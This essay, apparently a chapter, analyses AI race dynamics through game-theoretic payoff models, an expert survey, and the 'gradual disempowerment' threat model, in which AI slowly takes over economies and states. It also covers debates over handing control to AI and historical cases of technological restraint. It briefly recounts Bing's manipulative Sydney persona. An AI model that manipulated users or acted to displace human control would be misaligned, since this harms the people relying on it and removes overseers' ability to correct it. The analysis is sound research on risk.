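Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain equals the loss when

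*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety.

The table applies their formulas to a race in which *μ* is 2. It shows how the chance of disaster varies with what the teams know about capabilities.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
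| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing more about capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that doesn't know its own strength has to choose one level of safety for all cases. A team that knows it is weak will take risks because it can't win otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is the size of its lead divided by *e*, so it takes little care when the second team is close behind.

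There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information, although knowing nothing is always safest. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which would also reduce the number of teams. They also suggest favouring technical approaches in which a team gains little by taking risks. In 2013 they thought real teams were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish benchmark scores for each new model, which probably brings them much closer to the more dangerous cases, in which teams know more.

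The model leaves out important possibilities, such as teams withdrawing or making an agreement. It also assumes that a team with enmity of 1 considers a world-ending disaster no worse than a rival's success, which would be strange for anyone who expected to die in the disaster.

### A game with three outcomes

In a simpler game, the loss from a disaster can vary. Two sides, A and B, each decide whether to race or hold back. The winner gets a prize worth 10, and each side loses *L* if there is a disaster. The other numbers are invented.

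If both hold back, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%. If only one races, it has a 90% chance of winning and the risk is 20%. If both race, each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk is 30%. A side's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 10, minus the risk of disaster times *L*. For example, if both hold back and *L* is 20, each side's expected payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75.

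The table gives A's payoffs for three values of *L*. B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the sides do | *L* = 10 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4.25 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| A races, B holds back | 5.20 | 3.20 | 1.20 |
| A holds back, B races | −1.20 | −3.20 | −5.20 |
| Both race | 0.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 |

When *L* is 10, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5.20 instead of 4.25 if B holds back, and 0.50 instead of −1.20 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0.50, although each would get 4.25 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. Racing is each side's best choice, whatever the other does, when *L* is below about 16.3.

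When *L* is 20, A does best by copying B. If B holds back, racing would reduce A's payoff from 3.75 to 3.20, because the extra risk outweighs the better chance of winning. But if B races, A loses less by racing too. It is therefore stable for both sides to race or for both to hold back, as in Alexander's country of electric shocks, and they may end up in either position. This is true for any *L* between about 16.3 and 27.

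If *L* is above 27, holding back is always best. At 30, for example, A would rather let B race alone than add to the risk by joining in.

Although the technology and the rivalry are the same in all three cases, what a side should do depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be and, in the middle range, on what it expects the other side to do. The more each side fears a disaster, the less confident it needs to be that the other will hold back. When *L* is 20, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 56% chance that B will. That threshold falls to 14% when *L* is 25 and rises to more than 90% when *L* is 17.

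Real rivals may also disagree about the danger, and one side's optimism can be enough to make both race. Suppose A thinks *L* is 20 but knows that B thinks it is 10. B will race whatever A does, so A will race too, even though A would have held back if B had. Evidence that persuaded B of the danger could therefore help A more than a faster research programme would.

### What verification changes

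Verification means checking what a rival is doing, for example by inspecting its data centres. Its value depends on which game the sides are playing. In the middle range, each side wants to hold back if the other does, so neither has a reason to cheat. Reliable inspections may then be all they need, because each can see that the other hasn't raced ahead out of fear.

When *L* is 10, inspections alone are not enough, because A gains 0.95 by racing even if it knows that B is holding back. But inspections allow B to threaten to race if it catches A racing. If B can respond early enough that the result is the same as if both had raced from the start, A's payoff from racing falls from 5.20 to 0.50. A chance of detection just above 20% is then enough to make holding back the better choice for A. B's threat is credible because racing is B's best response once A has started.

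Detection has to come early for this to work, because inspectors who discover a secret project the day before it succeeds are too late to stop it. An agreement could instead impose a penalty, such as losing access to chips. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a penalty of slightly more than 1.9 would cancel the gain from racing against a side that held back.

This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because the information is different. In their model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can work out how much safety to sacrifice. Inspectors tell each side whether its rival is keeping a promise, ideally without revealing how far ahead or behind the rival is. Completely separating the two may be impossible, because the size of a training run is evidence of both a rival's compliance and its capability.

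Verification helps least when *L* is 30, because each side would hold back anyway. The danger then is that one side wrongly believes *L* is low, which better evidence about the technology would remedy.

### Is AI really an arms race?

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people too readily assume AI developers are in an arms race, and so dismiss slowing down before they have thought about it. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, she described the reasoning she had disputed, the familiar worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, will take its place.

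Grace compares several games. In her arms race, building weapons costs 1, and a side that builds while the other does not takes everything the other has, worth 10. Each side should therefore build, regardless of what the other does. In her "suicide race", everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, so nobody should. In a third game, there is a 50% chance that building destroys everyone and a 50% chance that the ordinary arms race follows. A side that builds alone expects to lose 1, compared with 0 if neither builds. But if the other side is going to build, building too reduces a side's expected loss from 10 to 6. Each side should therefore do what it expects the other to do.

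In Grace's game, the best choice also depends on the chance of doom. Racing is always best when that chance is below 45%, and never best when it is above 90%. She reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. At those odds, racing is the best choice in the simple game. But in this game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If the chance of doom is 10%, building alone stops being worthwhile once extinction is about eight times as bad as such a defeat. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, since it would also kill their children and everyone else's.

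In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between capabilities and safety. In one example, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts no effort into safety. Even so, the best strategy in the model is to put everything into safety and certainly lose the race, because half of one side's safety work also protects the other, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance to win unsafely. This result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace admits that her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether going faster is wise.

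She also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that everyone is constantly tempted to break. Almost everyone refrains from eating sand without a treaty, because nobody benefits from eating it. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, spreading good information might be enough to stop most of them. Social disapproval can also work without a central authority, as it does for many things people would be ashamed to do.

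Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers those who point out that the companies are plainly racing by arguing that racing may not be in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares developers to cities that each hurry to pull a wooden horse through the gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities do this, she argues, is a poor reason to copy them.

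The distinction matters because developers use the race to justify putting other people at risk, and to dismiss attempts at agreement by saying their rivals will never stop. Both arguments hold only if racing really is in the rivals' interest. If the rivals are mistaken about that, someone might persuade them to stop.

The best reply comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists point out that no world government protects states from their rivals, so each has to provide for its own security. A government can't be sure what a rival is doing in secret, and even a peaceful rival may later change leaders. If AI gave a rival a lasting military advantage, a state that had trusted that rival might never recover. A cautious leader might therefore join a race to develop AI even while wishing that nobody would race.

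The two-sided game can include this fear. So far, the loser has only missed the prize. Suppose instead that losing to a rival has a payoff of −10, as bad as winning is good. Racing is then always best until *L* reaches about 43, and holding back is always best only above 64. At an *L* of 30, where both sides previously held back, both now race, even though a disaster is three times as bad as a defeat. Realists can therefore accept that AI is very dangerous and still recommend racing.

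However, the argument applies equally to both sides. China and the United States might each build AI quickly because they fear domination by the other. If so, each could reduce the pressure on the other to race by credibly promising not to use AI to attack or overthrow it. Grace notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that they slow down together.

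Realism also gives much less support to the claim that companies in the same country are forced to race, since Congress could require all American companies to take the same precautions. Realists might object that this would reduce the American lead, but a lead is useful only if someone eventually uses it, and improving safety would be a good use. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution and still wins.

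Finally, the realist argument assumes that the winner of the race will control the system it builds. A state gains no security from building a system that nobody can control. Grace and the realists therefore disagree mainly about how likely that outcome is, and about whether an uncontrolled system would be much worse than one controlled by a rival.

### What 272 experts said

Experts on AI risk consider competition one of the most serious dangers, but one that people can reduce. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

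The experts considered how much harm 24 risks might cause over the next five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. For each risk within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

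The experts were asked to assume that organisations and governments continued their existing practices. They gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, which tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval: 12.0% to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to about 7% if organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI's risks. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by about as much, from 21.5% to 12%.

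Saeri and colleagues describe the danger as a collective action problem, because a company that slows down to improve safety bears all the lost business while most of the benefit goes to others. They therefore doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough, and suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause.

The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the experts don't see competition as irresistible. But they were asked to assume that "pragmatic" efforts would happen, not to estimate whether competing companies and states would make them. Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined a reporting rule and another a treaty. The researchers caution that a large fall may mean that a risk is easier to reduce, or only that it had more room to fall. Room to fall can't explain the whole difference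 here, since some risks that started higher fell by no more.

The percentages are less reliable than the comparison between risks. Many respondents specialise in AI risk and some nominated themselves, so they may worry more than other experts do. About 79% came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Since a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, the experts' 16.6% estimate should not be read as the chance that a race will kill a million people.

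## Could people lose the power to steer by small steps?

Competition puts pressure on people's choices about AI and could also leave them with fewer choices. Companies and governments may keep handing work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that enough small handovers could permanently end people's influence over their own civilisation. No AI system would have to rebel, and each handover might look sensible to the people who made it.

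Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people at all, however imperfectly. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes, staff the army and pass on ideas, so they tend to break down if people's needs go unmet for too long. The researchers suspect that this dependence protects people more than their deliberate influence does, and think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

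### Economies, cultures and states

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and payments for labour have been about 60% of it for over a century. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because somebody else wants the customer's work. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply than people could, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

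Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement too. Employers would also save on training, since they could copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing power. Students might stop preparing for jobs they expect AI to take, which would leave employers with fewer skilled people to hire and another reason to automate.

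Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people could lose influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a custom that ruined its followers tended to die out. AI can now write, recommend and respond to ideas, so a harmful idea might one day spread without many human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other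 companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating, so the example shows only that machines can help an idea persist.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to give their subjects more say. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue instead of taxes, can more easily ignore their citizens. But even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order to shoot. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI ran the security forces, any government could ignore its citizens more safely than an oil state can now.

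A healthy system may not be able to correct a failing one. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, Kulveit and colleagues argue, this would only shift the burden, because citizens would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. A failing system can also damage a healthy one. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers could use their profits to sway legislators and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

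### What the argument assumes

Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that employers and governments will want to use AI. But they mostly assume that AI will become better than people at almost everything, including making decisions. If customers keep paying for human carers, or companies still need human judgement, people will keep some of their bargaining power.

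We also have little direct evidence of what institutions do once they stop needing people. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the ministries and the army. No state has ever been able to do without its citizens entirely, and we can't tell from oil states how such a state would behave.

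The claim that the loss would be permanent is weaker still, because it requires people in every country to miss or waste every chance to recover. Kulveit and colleagues go further and call human extinction a plausible result. Extinction would also require that no person or machine keeps supplying people with what they need to live.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks events so far count against such predictions. In an October lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people who expect AI to displace humanity would have predicted much higher unemployment by now, given what AI can already do. However, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. Healthy employment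 in 2026 is therefore compatible with both views. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends unsupervised and how complex legislation becomes. Ball accepted that he could be proved wrong if autonomous AI companies began to beat those run by people.

### A tax office hands over its work

Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who ask AI which laws to pass, then how to write them, and finally what existing laws say. The politicians formally remain in charge. A tax office could go through similar steps, and invented numbers illustrate what it would lose at each step.

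Suppose 50 officers settle 60,000 disputed tax returns a year. Each works 1,500 hours, which allows 75 minutes per case. The office first buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends a decision. Officers still read the files and decide for themselves, so they make fewer mistakes and nobody loses a job.

The officers nearly always agree with the recommendations, so the office lets the AI draft the decisions. Checking a draft takes 30 minutes, so the office needs only 20 officers. Auditors later find that the officers' corrections introduce more errors than they remove. The ministry then lets the AI decide. The law still requires a human signature, so two officers stay on to sign, and they have three minutes for each case.

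| What the AI does | Officers | Minutes per case | Cases the office could settle without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | 50 | 75 | 100% |
| Drafts | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Decides | 2 | 3 | 4% |

Either of the last two officers can legally refuse to sign. But examining one case properly takes 75 minutes, in which an officer could sign 25 others. With only three minutes per case, an officer has to rely on the AI's own summary to decide which cases look suspicious. Officers can refuse occasionally, but refusing routinely would bring the office to a halt.

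The office loses most of its power to refuse the whole arrangement at an earlier point, when it lets 30 officers go during the drafting stage. The AI has not formally decided anything yet, and the job cuts look like an ordinary saving. The ministry could hire people again later, but it would have few experienced officers left to train them. If the tax code had meanwhile become too complicated for people to apply, new staff would not be enough.

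Taxpayers may well be better off, with faster and more accurate decisions, but there is less to stop a bad order. If a minister wanted the office to pursue political opponents, 50 officers would have to go along with it, and any of them could tell a newspaper. Two officers reading summaries might not notice. The AI might refuse if its developer had trained it to reject unlawful orders, but citizens would then be relying on the developer instead of their civil servants.

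The office could keep some of its independence cheaply. If officers settled a random tenth of the cases without seeing the AI's answers, they would need 7,500 hours a year, the work of five people. This would preserve their skill and give the ministry an independent check on the AI's errors. A tax office can afford this because it has no competitors. A private lender that kept five extra people might lose business to one that didn't, unless the law required both to keep them.

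AI companies have already handed much of their own coding to AI. Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how much Anthropic's engineers could still do without Claude, which would be a better measure of their power to refuse its help.

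### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lost out to machines have historically organised against them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may organise better than the weavers did, because many are highly skilled professionals. Other people's livelihoods will depend on AI, so he expects political conflict between the two groups, with different results in America, Europe and China.

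Kulveit and colleagues say that people might try to stop the process, and they propose ways to do it. But they devote little attention to conflict and assume that AI-powered surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it threatened a government. Jedlička is right to question this. For that to work, police forces would have to become dependent on AI before the public revolted, and nobody knows whether they would.

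Their theory offers a better answer because it explains why resistance sometimes works. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios could not yet do without them, and workers lose that power as AI learns to do their jobs. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' effect was often short-lived. People are therefore most likely to win concessions early, while employers and governments still need them.

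Mass unemployment would probably cause a political revolt while citizens could still vote and soldiers could still disobey. But a slow loss of influence in a country where everyone was getting richer, which is closer to relative disempowerment, would give people much less reason to protest.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state which gives up some of AI's benefits to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind states that don't. The strongest economies could then belong to the countries whose people have the least power. But economic growth alone usually takes many decades to change the balance of power between countries that much, so governments might have time to agree on common limits.

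### Law and ownership

Pensioners already live well without anyone needing their work, because they have savings, legal rights and votes. Perhaps everyone could live like that if people owned the machines and wrote the laws.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, citing the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with great wealth and power but lost much of their influence to entrepreneurs, because the new wealth came from industry. The comparison applies more to people who own houses and farmland than to those who own shares in AI companies. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose relative power than that they will become destitute.

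Law is a more promising protection. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* includes the principle that human political, social and economic institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs. Legislators could reserve certain decisions for people, limit what AI systems may own, or tax AI revenue to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues recommend similar measures, but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

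Companies mostly obey laws such as bans on child labour, partly because inspectors, judges and police officers enforce them. If AI took over enforcement, people could no longer be sure that a law written to protect them would do so. This is a reason to keep capable people in courts, tax offices and armies even where shops and factories automate completely.

Some writers doubt that states will reach that point. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AGI would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people. If they are right, governments will still need officials, who can refuse orders. Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, argues that the institutions and markets around AI matter more than how intelligent it becomes. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that, but they are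 less hopeful than some writers that good institutions will stay good once they no longer need the people they serve.

### Should people hand over decisions on purpose?

In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether people should deliberately give decisions to superintelligent AI. Ball had already described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will end up directing society. He said that people hold this view because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despises it.

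Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that the same reasoning applies to curing diseases or preventing disasters. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

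Mills also collected remarks by Amodei, including one that people would want to hand "life-critical" cases over to AI. But Amodei had said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios stood by its report.

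The dispute is easier to follow if we separate three claims: that people will lose control, that they should give it up, and that letting AI do a task is different from letting it govern.

People who predict that humans will lose control often hope to prevent it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, warned that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and gave this as a reason for joining. Christiano was worried about a sudden loss through automated AI research, not a gradual one. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, wrote that key decisions across global society "could be transferred from humans to machines". Harari's fear is closer to gradual disempowerment. Castro quotes him as saying that within 5 to 20 years nobody may understand finance, politics or science, even if no government formally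 hands over power.

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, uses "handoverism" for the view that people should hand control to AI. She discusses a recent defence of it by Scott Alexander, who hoped in 2014 that a benevolent superintelligence would end destructive competition. On Teslo's reading, Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit, provided people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent.

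Voters already hand most decisions to politicians, but they can elect different ones a few years later. If they agreed to hand power to an AI that no later vote could remove, they would also be deciding for people not yet born, who cannot consent.

Teslo also describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not want AI to rule but saw no alternative, because he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and feared that everyone might die. If governments could stop or delay superintelligence, he would lose his main reason for accepting a handover to AI, but this would not affect Alexander's argument.

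It is unclear how many people in the field agree with either of them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. But Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so this is at best a rough impression.

Amodei is right that letting AI complete a task is different from letting it govern. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Most of the remarks Mills collected are about tasks, but one is harder to classify. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought worth rewarding in people, perhaps based on human values. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

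Even if Amodei's denial is sincere, it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues. The tax office handed over only tasks, yet by the end it could settle just 4% of its cases without AI. To prevent this, people need a rule against letting AI govern, and they also need to remain able to take tasks back. Amodei partly recognises the problem, since he would slow or stop automation in some cases, such as when AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision.

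His rivals have the same difficulty. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit how far AI's abilities exceed people's. But OpenAI also sells systems that take over more and more work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the companies reject handover without having a stable alternative, and that not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that is no worse. He also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, saying that organisations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

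## Have societies held back or redirected valuable technologies before?

Anyone who proposes not building superintelligence has to explain why people would give up something so valuable. An answer may lie in past cases of technological restraint, where people held back from a technology they could have developed and would have gained from. Two research projects have collected such cases, largely with AI in mind.

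### Two collections of cases

Matthijs Maas described the larger collection in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) and elsewhere put its size at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed analysis. Some cases are long delays. The flying shuttle, which speeds up weaving, appeared only in 1733, after people had been weaving for five thousand years. Nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries, because inventors and investors wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

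Governments have also considered and dropped projects. One was Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early version of the internet.

Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would predict from rational self-interest and often better than people expected at the time. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, another version of the essay, Maas calls the work a first look at unfinished research and does not yet favour restraint as a strategy for AI.

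The cases are too mixed for their total number to be strong evidence. Nobody had thought of the flying shuttle, so nobody was holding back from it. The sawmill investors may count as restrained because they feared the law, but the law they feared didn't exist.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter definition. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then choose promising ones to study. Their list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases they have investigated and 11 they consider plausible but have not investigated.

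AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's three investigations, which cover geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering could limit global warming by reflecting sunlight. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of that amount, but climate scientists and activists have blocked most of the research. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month earlier.

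AI Impacts concludes that social norms can outweigh very large incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. Regulators get the blame if they approve something harmful but little credit if they approve something useful, so they have good reason to refuse. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young and small. After one prestigious climate scientist broke the taboo on geoengineering in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

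The main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. AI Impacts can't tell whether the temptation in its cases was worth closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who could have kept the money.

### Six cases

The six cases below cover weapons, medicine and energy. Most involve restraint, while renewable energy is a case of redirection.

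| Technology | What people gave up | Substitutes | Could others see a breach? | Who decided | Target | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A deterrent of their own | An ally's protection, for some | Partly | Governments, under pressure from the superpowers | Whether to build, country by country | Since 1968, with four new nuclear states, one of which disarmed |
| Biological weapons | A cheap means of mass killing | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Rarely | Governments | Whether to build | Treaty in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union broke it for years |
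| Recombinant DNA | Some experiments | Safer versions of the experiments | Mostly | Scientists, then public funders | Pace, then direction | The pause lasted seven months; revised safety rules remain |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | New ways to have children or prevent inherited disease | IVF, donors, embryo testing | Often only after a birth | Governments and scientific bodies | Use | No known cloned person; gene editing until 2018 |
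| Nuclear power | Low-carbon electricity | Coal, gas, hydropower | Yes | Voters, legislatures, regulators | Pace, and in some countries whether to build | Decades in Italy; France kept building |
| Renewable energy | Public money | It was itself the substitute | Does not apply | Governments and campaigners | Direction | Decades, unevenly |

Nobody prevented the invention of nuclear weapons. Garrison Lovely's Guardian essay *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025) quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who says that if the United States had not built a bomb during the Second World War, it is unclear when or even whether anyone would have. The Americans had started because they wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but by then everyone knew that such a weapon worked, so the Soviet test is weak evidence of what would have happened without the American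 project.

Governments have done much better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, in Asterisk, collects gloomy early forecasts. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet chosen not to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed 10 more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built nuclear weapons since, and South Africa dismantled its six. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, with about 12,187 warheads between them at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

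The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first. France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes stayed out, and inspectors could check only the sites that a government declared. Robichaud gives much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to later measures. The superpowers protected allies who gave up the bomb and put pressure on those who wanted it. Exporters agreed on controls, and countries that cheated faced sanctions or, in Iraq and Syria, Israeli air strikes. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these.

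Most countries that held back from nuclear weapons did so early. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. So 14 of the 31 stopped before launching a programme, but more than half of those that launched one succeeded. Lovely writes that most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear programmes were abandoned, which is misleading if many of them never got past exploration.

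The restraint is also under strain. SIPRI (2026) finds that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, after decades of efforts to reduce their role. DW (2026) reports that Sweden and Finland have drastically changed their nuclear policies since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) recounts how the treaty's members failed to agree at a review conference in May, as they had in 2015 and 2022.

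President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

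The treaty therefore failed to restrain one of its main sponsors. It may still have restrained others, since a government that might have started a programme openly would now have to hide it from its neighbours and many of its own scientists. But a successfully hidden programme leaves no evidence, so we can't say how many governments have kept their promise.

**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 biologists who had learned to combine genetic material from different organisms published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) calls this a first in the history of science. The biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to continue under strict conditions. The riskiest work would need airlocks and special ventilation, according to Nautilus'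 *Will humans be able to control computers that are smarter than us?*, and researchers would have to use weakened microbes that would die outside the laboratory. These conditions helped shape the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research.

Lovely says biologists "initially banned" recombinant DNA experiments, but they voluntarily paused only some of them, for about seven months. By 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The biologists had a much larger effect on how people did the research than on when its benefits arrived.

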